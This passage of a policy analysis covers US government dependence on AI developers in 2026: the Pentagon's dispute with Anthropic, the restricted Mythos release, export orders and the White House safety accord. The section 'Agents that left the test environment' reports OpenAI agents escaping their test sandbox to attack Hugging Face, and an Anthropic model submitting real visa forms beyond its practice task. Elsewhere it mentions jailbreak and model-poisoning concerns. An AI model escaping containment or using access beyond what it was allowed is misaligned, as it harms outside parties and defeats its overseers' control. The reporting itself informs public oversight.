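Public programmes also move slowly by the industry's standards. Genesis selected its first projects eight months after its launch. The Atlantic Council (2026), a Washington think tank, counted about eighteen frontier models from the leading laboratories during the eight months its own AI commission was at work.

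### Three proposals for a public builder

The best-known proposal came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach artificial general intelligence before China. The plan was less radical than its name suggests, because the commission recommended long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and top priority for their supplies. Congress has not created such a programme. Officials now compare Genesis to the Manhattan Project, but Genesis has a different goal.

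Sitaraman and Pascal's *The National Security Case for Public AI* (Vanderbilt University, September 2024) proposed that the government own data centres, datasets and models alongside the private ones, and employ staff to run them. It also proposed regulating the private industry like a public utility. One rule would keep chip makers, cloud providers and model developers separate, much as earlier laws stopped railways from owning the coal companies whose goods they carried.

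Their main argument is about independence. Elon Musk withheld his Starlink satellite service from a Ukrainian attack, and they ask whether one person should be able to undermine government policy like this. A public model would give the government an alternative even if only agencies used it, because a supplier that refused a request or raised its price would know that the government could do the work itself. In the earlier rule, a public model would limit how far *s* falls after a refusal.

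Building a public model works only if the model is good enough for the task. An agency could summarize documents with a model a year behind the frontier, but it would be at a disadvantage in finding software flaws if its opponent had a better model. Kim doubts that the state needs to build a model at all. When genetically modified crops appeared in the 1990s, governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply and who had to prove that they were safe, rather than starting competing research programmes. Such rules are a good answer to worries about public safety, but they don't help an army whose supplier switches a system off.

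Policy and the market have mostly moved away from the Vanderbilt proposal. NAIRR still depends on the dominant firms, as it did when Sitaraman and Pascal criticized it for doing so. They thought even the $455 million President Biden requested for FASST, an Energy Department AI programme, might be too little. The $150 million for the laboratories' work with industry is about a third of that. The market has also become more integrated. *Who Will Make Money on AI*, a CNAS report from May 2026, lists Nvidia's investments in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the kind of link between chip makers and model developers that a strict separation rule would restrict.

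In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed that the United States and its allies train frontier models jointly with companies at a few heavily guarded sites. His main argument was that, if trends continued, only the richest companies and states could afford to train these models. The data centre for a training run in 2030 would use about 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce, and reaching that scale would take hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Belfield thought that a joint project could be safer and more legitimate than a corporate or purely national one, and that allies would join to get access to scarce chips. The project would begin with a pilot and grow if the pilot went well.

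No allied pilot is publicly known to be under way. Belfield was right that costs would rise steeply, but the companies raised the money themselves, so governments had less reason to step in. The partnership was the last of four institutions he described. The first, domestic regulation of large training runs, lost much of its basis in the United States when Trump rescinded Biden's reporting requirement.

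### Could not, or would not

Officials have said they can't close the gap. In January 2026 Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, said her agency "will be priced out of" some capabilities at the very highest end, according to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*. She wanted researchers to have the next level down and to stay within "shooting distance" of the top. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said the regional hubs would pool computing at a scale no federal program "could achieve alone".

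The table shows how long the four largest technology firms would take to spend the same amount as various public programmes or proposals, at an even rate of $725 billion a year.

| Public sum | Amount | Time for the four firms to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| Federal money for the NAIRR pilot | $30 million | 22 minutes |
| AI models at the national laboratories, through 2026 | $150 million | under 2 hours |
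| NAIRR task force's request, over six years | $2.6 billion | 31 hours |
| Federal non-defence AI research, fiscal 2025 | $3.3 billion | 40 hours |
| Genesis commitments, July 2026 | over $5 billion | over 60 hours |
| Target for federal non-defence AI research, fiscal 2026 | $32 billion | 16 days |

The comparison makes a public effort look more hopeless than it is, because the government would have to match only one developer, not four companies that sell computing to the whole world. The Manhattan Project's share of American output, 0.3 percent, would be roughly $90 billion a year today. That is less than half of Amazon's planned capital spending but enough for a serious attempt.

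Congress also turned down much smaller requests for AI research money, which it could have met. The $32 billion target in the last row came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. In 2021 the commission asked for non-defence AI research funding to double every year, reaching $16 billion in fiscal 2025, but the government spent about a fifth of that. Frazier and Rozenshtein recall that Congress gave nearly $1 billion to a joint research project with industry when the United States fell behind Japan in semiconductors.

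Congress neglected AI research, but this shortfall isn't good evidence that it decided against a public frontier model. As far as the public record shows, it never seriously considered building one. The commission's target was for research, and CSIS regards public and private research as complements because public money pays for early ideas that companies later turn into products. Full funding would probably have produced more basic research and more trained researchers, many of whom would have gone to work for the same companies.

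Staffing is the stronger evidence of dependence. The CNAS report describes pay packages for AI engineers in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Some engineers might work for less, as jhallard suggests, but a government trying to attract them would presumably keep the technical staff it already has. NSF lost more than 500 workers in 2025, and the government's cybersecurity agency lost about a third of its staff through budget cuts. In May 2026, Frazier and Rozenshtein were still urging Congress to pass the AI Talent Act, which would bring more AI experts into government.

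The two readings fit different periods. In 2022 the government had a large enough computer and could have hired a small team, so not building a public model was a choice, or at least an oversight. By 2026 it could still have found the money, but it would have needed years to assemble the people, and the companies would have kept improving their models in the meantime.

Recent budgets give little sign that Washington regrets this dependence. Most of the visible money helps scientists use AI, and little of it pays for people who could train a frontier model. Even this spending has caused friction. In November 2026 Darío Gil, who leads Genesis, rejected reports that his office had diverted other research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The main uncertainty is classified work. Jamison reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which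 looks after the country's nuclear weapons, is to develop classified AI, but the scale of that work isn't public.

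## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government without its own frontier model can accept a supplier's terms, try to force better ones, or buy elsewhere. Between 2024 and 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, did all three with Anthropic. It accepted the company's limits on military use of its Claude models for about two years. When Anthropic would not drop the last two limits, the department threatened to compel it to. The department then shut the company out of military work but never moved to take it over.

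The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. She drew her facts from the government's file and from sworn statements by Anthropic's staff, most of which the government did not contest. The chronology is therefore solid, but the descriptions of what Anthropic's engineers can and cannot do to a model come largely from the company.

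### Claude in classified work

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, through other contractors' platforms. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Officials vetted the company for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. It then received a defence award worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

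Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

Anthropic could do very little to enforce those two limits. Once it had handed a model to the department or a main contractor, it could not read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. Any change meant training a new model, which the department and its cloud providers tested before anyone could use it. The armed forces therefore had access to Claude and something close to custody of it, but they lacked permission for two uses and had no control over how Anthropic would train the next model.

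### The two limits

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a wider deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted to replace every restriction with a single clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance on different grounds. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. That objection would weaken as models improved. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes possible things that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing laws, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Better models would strengthen the legal argument, and a promise to stay within the law does not address the concern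 that the law is out of date.

The department's case was about who should decide how the military uses AI. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract. AFPI, the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, argues that a company may turn down military business but cannot become embedded in military systems and keep a "private veto" over lawful operations. This argument has some force. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, Anthropic's leaders said in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but few commanders would want to call a supplier during an operation.

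Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage policy. Amodei had also offered more than once to help the department switch to another supplier.

### Ultimatum, ban and designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an account that the government has not disputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's worries understandable, and said that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from military and other federal work. Or the department might use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide Claude without the limits.

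The two threats contradict each other, because the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national defence, while the designation treated it as a danger to national security. Lin later cited this contradiction as evidence that officials did not believe the company was dangerous. Both threats still make sense as bargaining tactics, because either one would have hurt Anthropic.

On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving the military and some others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted on X, telling the department to make the designation and barring every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

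The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum dated 2 March, Hegseth signed the determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received its notices on 4 March. On 5 March the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Yet on the morning of 4 March, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on new contract language.

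### Two statutes and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes, and the company challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March. Congress passed Section 3252 of Title 10 in 2011, after a foreign intelligence service had used a USB drive to get malware onto classified military networks, according to Lawfare. Section 4713 of Title 41 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two statutes define a supply-chain risk similarly, but small differences in wording decided both cases.

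| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage it, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| What the department can exclude | Suppliers to national security systems | Products that contractors supply or use in performing covered contracts |
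| Court | Federal district court, northern California | Federal appeals court, District of Columbia (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling in 2026 | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |

The courts had already reached different results in the spring. Lin blocked the government's actions on 26 March, and her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* noted that officials had never before applied the label to a domestic company. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed a limited financial loss for one company against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the military obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

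In August Lin held that section 3252 covers covert hostile acts, and that a supplier does not commit one by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. The statute requires the secretary to tell Congress which milder measures he considered, but he mentioned none in his six identical letters. The government conceded that no law supported his ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic.

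Lin went further and found that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing. Part of her evidence was that the government's explanation kept changing. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might well shut Claude off during a military operation. A week later the government had dropped that claim and argued instead that the company might secretly "poison" a future version.

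At the DC Circuit in Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" as requiring no bad motive. In their view, it was enough that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, which changed how the product worked. Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could choose a clean break over a slow review of every system that used Claude. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, objecting that under the majority's reading, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

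The rulings can be reconciled as readings of two statutes, since the majority accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, but they are harder to reconcile on the facts. Lin concluded that the department punished Anthropic for its public criticism, whereas the D.C. Circuit found no such link and attributed the department's action to the refused contract term. The courts also drew different conclusions from the department's continued negotiations. The majority took them as evidence that officials bore no grudge against the company for its advocacy, while Lin thought that a government which really feared sabotage would not still have been trying to sign a contract.

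The technical facts are also in dispute. The court's majority relied on occasions when Claude had refused government requests. The best-documented case involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which in 2025 was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic later resolved the refusals the court cited, and that the government had abandoned its claim that the company could tamper with Claude Gov after delivery. The remaining argument, that whoever trains a model shapes what it will do, is true and applies equally to OpenAI, Google and xAI.

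Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that reaches every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November because it saw no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because the D.C. Circuit has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

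In the meantime, the exclusion under section 4713 remains in force, and contractors may not use Claude for work on covered defence contracts. Lin's permanent injunction protects Anthropic from the other measures. Neither ruling obliges the department to buy from Anthropic.

### Whether other suppliers could replace Claude

Civilian agencies dropped Claude with little visible trouble. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it immediately, and it was gone from the Treasury's systems within a week. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model to serve the Food and Drug Administration. The leading models seem to be close substitutes for general office work, although this evidence doesn't show how well the replacements performed.

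Military systems were harder to change. Officials called Claude an unacceptable risk but gave themselves six months to remove it. In his post, Hegseth required Anthropic to keep supplying the department during that time. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that relied on Claude. Switching was possible but slow, probably because Anthropic had arrived first and each new model needed security testing.

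OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, but the terms it accepted are unclear. Hegseth's January order required the "any lawful use" clause, and he told Amodei that the other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. But in an internal memo that later reached the press, Amodei wrote that OpenAI and the department had apparently agreed on a "safety layer", which he dismissed as "safety theater". His judgement of the safeguard is worth little, because he was criticizing a rival on the day he lost the customer. His description does suggest that OpenAI asked for a safeguard and got one. If OpenAI kept limits close to Anthropic's, the department was objecting less to the limits than to Anthropic itself, or to who would enforce them. If the safeguard was only for show, OpenAI had accepted the terms that Anthropic refused.

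The argument that the government could easily replace Anthropic weakened in April, when the company announced Mythos. On 17 April, Amodei had constructive talks with senior White House officials about working together on the model. Around the same time, news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, whose section 4713 exclusion of Anthropic was then in force. Officials may have relied on the phase-out period, which was still running. The government wanted Mythos enough to return to a supplier it had described as hostile six weeks earlier.

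Hegseth's remark about his many other suppliers was a negotiator's boast, but it was roughly accurate in February. Two months later, it was less accurate for finding software vulnerabilities. How easily a government can replace a developer depends on which developer released the best model most recently, and that changes several times a year.

### Why exclusion and not seizure

The file the government gave the court doesn't compare the available options. The only analysis in it, the Michael memorandum, is dated after the president's announcement and doesn't discuss the Defense Production Act or ownership. Any account of why officials chose exclusion is therefore an inference from their circumstances.

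Excluding Anthropic was quick and required no money, no vote in Congress and no plan for running an AI company. The president and the defense secretary announced it in two social media posts. Compelling the company to cooperate would have led to the legal uncertainty over forced retraining that Rozenshtein described. Seizing the company to remove two lines from a contract would have required a new statute and a very large payment.

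Compulsion would also have gained the department little. The department was already using Anthropic's model on systems that the company could not access. An order under the Act could perhaps have removed the contractual limits, but the department would still have depended on Anthropic's researchers for the next model. The government itself argued that a resentful developer might hide flaws in a future version. Seizure or forced supply would have been a poor remedy for that danger, because the developer's staff would have been training military models under orders. If the danger was not real, the government had less reason for the designation.

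The same argument also makes the government's actual remedy, switching to another outside company, look odd. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. At the oral argument in May, Katsas and Rao dwelt on how unpredictable such models are, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. If the trouble is that an outside company trains a model nobody can fully inspect, switching companies doesn't solve it. Training a military model in-house would come closer, and so would paying for much better inspection. There is no public sign that the dispute led the department to train its own model.

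The department could have changed supplier under ordinary contract law, a point Lawfare makes against the government. Lin agreed that it may use any AI vendor it likes. An analysis of section 3252 in Just Security describes the section as a tailored power for protecting the most sensitive military systems, and warns against using it to settle an argument over contract terms. The designation was therefore harsher than switching suppliers and much milder than taking one over. Officials may have wanted to warn other companies. Lin thought so, and inferred that the "public example" was presumably meant for other AI developers and defence contractors. If so, the designation was a way to influence suppliers the government meant to keep.

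### What the industry feared

There was talk of a takeover during the dispute, including Dean Ball's phrase "quasi-nationalization," but companies raised different fears in court. Trade associations representing government contractors told Lin that their members had terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and begun to worry that officials could treat them as they had treated Anthropic, without findings or a hearing. The associations wanted predictable rules for selling to the government, and Lin's account of their filings mentions no fear of a takeover.

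Anthropic received inquiries from more than 100 worried business customers. It estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by at least half and its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Investors asked questions too, and Ball had warned that a designation alone might put them off. But the D.C. Circuit noted that the company's reported valuation had passed $900 billion since the exclusion. Lin refused to read much into Anthropic's growth, because her injunction had been blocking the harshest measures since March. Her caution is fair, although the injunction did not lift the section 4713 exclusion. Investors apparently stayed with a company that its own government had called a security risk, at least while a court was blocking the harshest measures.

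Some AI researchers sided with Anthropic in the dispute. Thirty-eight employees of leading AI companies argued in a brief that the government's actions would chill professional debate, and staff at OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in a personal capacity. Signing a brief is much easier than resigning, but a government that took over a laboratory would need people like these, and some of them publicly backed a competitor that had refused the military. By Anthropic's count, outside parties filed 15 briefs in the Washington case, and AFPI says it wrote the only one supporting the government.

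### The refusal as a test

The cooperation explanation fits the first two years well. The government got capable models and a supplier willing to support most military work, with no documented supply-chain concerns. Neither limit is publicly known to have prevented an operation. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, but Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to it.

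The department wanted authority over permitted uses as well as access, or it would have had no reason to issue threats. It was prepared to lose a supplier that its own secretary had praised. Cooperation continued in a reduced form, as Anthropic offered to help with the handover and the two later worked together on Mythos. Cooperation therefore explains why the government saw little need to own Anthropic before the dispute, but not how it behaved after the company refused.

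The government never accepted the two limits in a new contract, although one would expect it to give way if it depended on Anthropic. But it kept using Claude during the phase-out, negotiated after announcing the ban and came back for Mythos, as one would expect from a buyer that needs the product. Accounts differ on how complete the break was. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse writes that the department cancelled its contracts, but the government told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended, which she attributed to her injunction.

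The department needed the industry more than it needed Anthropic, but it could switch suppliers only while another leading developer would accept its terms. If OpenAI and Google had adopted Anthropic's two limits, the department would have had to accept them, use a weaker model or resort to compulsion after all. That gave it good reason to punish the first company that refused. This motive is speculative, however, and if Lin is right that officials were angry about public criticism, the designation may have come more from anger than from strategy.

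Competition among AI developers best explains why nobody needed to seize anything. Hegseth had other suppliers, said so, and bought from one. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how a government would treat a company without close rivals. Anthropic came closer to that position with Mythos, and officials responded with talks. But Anthropic was offering them Mythos on terms both sides could accept, so the talks don't show how officials would respond to a refusal. No developer without a close rival has publicly withheld its best model from the armed forces.

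The law limited the government's methods more than its goal. Officials claimed powers they lacked, and Lin struck down the broadest measures, but the exclusion from defence work survived under the other statute. Nobody tried to take Anthropic over, so neither court had to decide whether the government could have. The designation is also consistent with the view that government control grows by steps. The National Law Review warns that if the D.C. Circuit's reading stands, the government could treat ordinary commercial features as supply-chain risks, including a provider's ability to cut off a customer who doesn't pay. Developers negotiating with the Pentagon would know that if they refused, they could lose the business of every defence contractor as well as the department's.

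## Who decides on release: Mythos, Fable 5 and the September accord

While the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over what the military may do with a model it already has, officials and companies were working out, mostly without new law, who decides whether a powerful model reaches customers. In April 2026 Anthropic made that decision alone. By December, according to a news report citing unnamed sources, the administration had rejected or pulled back several models.

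### Anthropic restricts Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. The company said the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that developers have not yet discovered or patched) in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not put it on general sale. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access to a handful of critical-infrastructure providers and committed $100 million to helping them repair their systems before attackers had a similar tool.

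According to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, nobody had the authority to demand this restraint, and no government could have stopped the company from selling the model to everyone. The laws of the time support most of this claim. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which follows in January 2027, make developers disclose what their most capable models can do, but neither lets a regulator halt a release. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks without saying by how much, and its enforcement powers did not begin until August. Anthropic therefore decided for itself how much risk was acceptable.

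The government also relied on Anthropic for the facts about Mythos. The claim that the model was dangerous came from the company, and an agency could check it properly only with access to the model. That gave the NSA one more reason to start using Mythos in April, despite the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic. The government did not control the model's distribution, so it had to ask the company for access.

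A restricted release also depends on the company's own security. Within weeks, the press reported that several people had got into Mythos, and into some of Anthropic's other models, without the company's permission.

Just Security proposes giving regulators a "pre-deployment pause authority". A developer could train, test and refine a model freely, but before broad release a regulator could test it and withhold it if the risk crossed a preset threshold, such as SB 53's 50 deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage. The design responds to the failure of an earlier California bill, SB 1047, whose critics feared that a required "kill switch" would discourage open-source development. However, the authority would apply only at release, and the worst events of the summer happened before release.

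### Two orders in ten days

President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up voluntary pre-release testing of frontier models, with reviews of up to 30 days and no licence requirement. The disclaimer about licensing applies only to the order's section on frontier models. Agencies kept the powers Congress had already given them, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days after the order.

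On the evening of 12 June the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The bureau cited a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting past the safeguards that stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls this the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips used to train it.

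American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order applied within Anthropic's own offices. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, which means such a ban bars many engineers from the models they built. The government could hardly have kept the order in force for long without damaging the developer. The dependence explanation predicts that kind of damage from a takeover, but here an order that left ownership unchanged was enough to threaten it.

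Commerce had reversed the ban on Fable 5 by 1 July, less than three weeks after it began. But the administration also extended restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

Graylin and Rosenwasser think the export order was a mistake that taught foreign customers not to rely on American AI. They also see it as the same authority Dario Amodei had endorsed in an essay that June, when he called for binding tests before release, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration's, and government power to block unsafe models. But the one-off order did not follow the kind of procedure Amodei proposed. A drug regulator tests a product against published standards before sale, and the manufacturer can contest the result. Commerce acted after the models were in use, because of one suspected flaw for which it gave no specific evidence.

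The command did show that Just Security had overstated the government's weakness. Washington could take a model off the market overnight, as long as the model ran on its developer's computers and the developer could not tell Americans from foreigners. A company that could reliably check nationality could have kept serving Americans under the same order, and export controls would do little about copies of weights already published.

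### Agents that left the test environment

An AI agent is a model that can take actions by itself, such as running programs or filling in web forms. In July a group of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack.

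OpenAI and other developers then disclosed a series of similar incidents. The disclosures often came weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found the problem, according to *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, a Reuters report carried by CNA.

In one of Anthropic's incidents, the company was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government (Hoefer 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

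These agents were still being tested, so a regulator who could only block releases would have had nothing to block. In each case the company had already decided to give a model tools and run it on its own premises, and outsiders bore some of the risk. A government would need to control more than releases. It would also need to know what happens inside the companies, and here it was relying on them to admit embarrassing failures.

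### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives of six companies signed an accord on "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes Elon Musk's xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that it creates no legally binding rules.

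The details came in stages. On 3 December the White House announced dates it had agreed with the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists them.

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce how it will introduce controls that keep models from entering digital or technical systems in unexpected ways.
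- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls.
- By the same date, each "will aim to have" an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The accord's arrangements closely resemble what American law requires of listed companies for their accounts, with internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Investors trust that system, as far as they do, because a regulator can punish companies that cheat and because common accounting standards define what the auditor checks. No regulator enforces the accord, and the companies are still working with officials on common standards. Each company hires its own auditor, sets its own minimum standards and has its own directors judge the result, and it still decides whether to release a model.

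The accord also leaves a gap in safety reporting, where trouble had arisen that summer. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, points out that companies promise to find and fix safety problems but need not notify a regulator and have no deadline for reporting. No federal law required developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities either.

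Still, the promises are public and have dates. If a signatory has no auditor in January, journalists and senators will be able to say so, which they could not do under any earlier voluntary arrangement between these firms and Washington. The third promise is still weak, because a company can miss it and truthfully say that it aimed to comply.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, the head of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the defence under secretary who wrote the Pentagon's risk memorandum on Anthropic. They report to the president and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director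 Jay Clayton* (2026).

The Force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that this started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. The members commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". According to a White House account, they did not discuss new laws or rules.

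The leaders' language was much tougher than their agenda. They warned that delayed notification of incidents by companies "will not be tolerated". Two days after the meeting, Clayton said Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat", and cited the visa applications as an example of why the Force was considering compulsory reports, according to MeriTalk (2026). He also rejected the idea that a company could blame its agents' autonomy, saying of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

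Michael received the job of designing the reporting system. On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency published the first document, a set of voluntary recommendations for preparing for and responding to incidents, as Hoefer reports.

By the 12 November meeting, the emphasis had moved from penalties to incentives. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic article that relays Bloomberg's reporting, says officials urged agencies to limit legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months to encourage AI companies to report them. An unnamed official said the existing grounds for regulatory action might be out of date and might discourage companies from sharing what they knew.

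Reuters described the same discussion differently, reporting that the officials were considering how to let banks, energy companies and other critical infrastructure providers report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. Legal relief for the victims of an attack is ordinary security policy, and a 2015 law on sharing cyber-threat information, due to expire in December, already gave companies some protection. The officials may have discussed both this and relief for the developer whose agent did the hacking, though the latter would contradict Clayton's statement in October.

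Other parts of the government could use existing law. Days after the accord, the FTC took steps toward legal action against AI companies over product safety. In October the Justice Department set up a task force, which it announced on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists its jobs, including coordinating criminal and civil enforcement and advising on legislation "without burdensome regulation". The task force's founding memorandum is mainly about foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI. A developer that loses control of its own agent is not an obvious target, though the memorandum's reference to corporate actors engaged in unlawful conduct might cover such a developer.

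### Encryption and the NSA's quiet reviews

On 2 December the NSA told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which should resist attacks by future quantum computers. AI companies had privately warned the government of unknown weaknesses in current encryption, according to *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times.

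Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said they had reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when. The companies restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. Congress had made discoveries about atomic weapons secret by statute in 1946, even when a private scientist made them, but no comparable law covered the companies' findings.

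*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports details that the companies left out. Since the summer, at least three developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google) had told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it. VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did.

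The joint statement may contain a polite objection to that request. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

VandeHei's larger claim is that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He writes that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models" and compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He names no model, date or legal power. Constantin (2026) repeated the story in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, but noted that her publication, The Next Web, had not verified it. In July a White House official had flatly denied that the government approves private companies' releases. Both accounts can be true only if "approval" means a formal decision and the NSA conveys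 its objections to companies in some other way.

The claim is plausible partly because the NSA, according to VandeHei, is the only federal agency with the staff and technical ability to test the best models by attacking them. It has tens of thousands of people at its headquarters and unmatched experience of breaking codes. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI, has an annual budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, according to Delo. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, so CAISSI would have had about $250,000 for each if it had tested them all and done nothing else.

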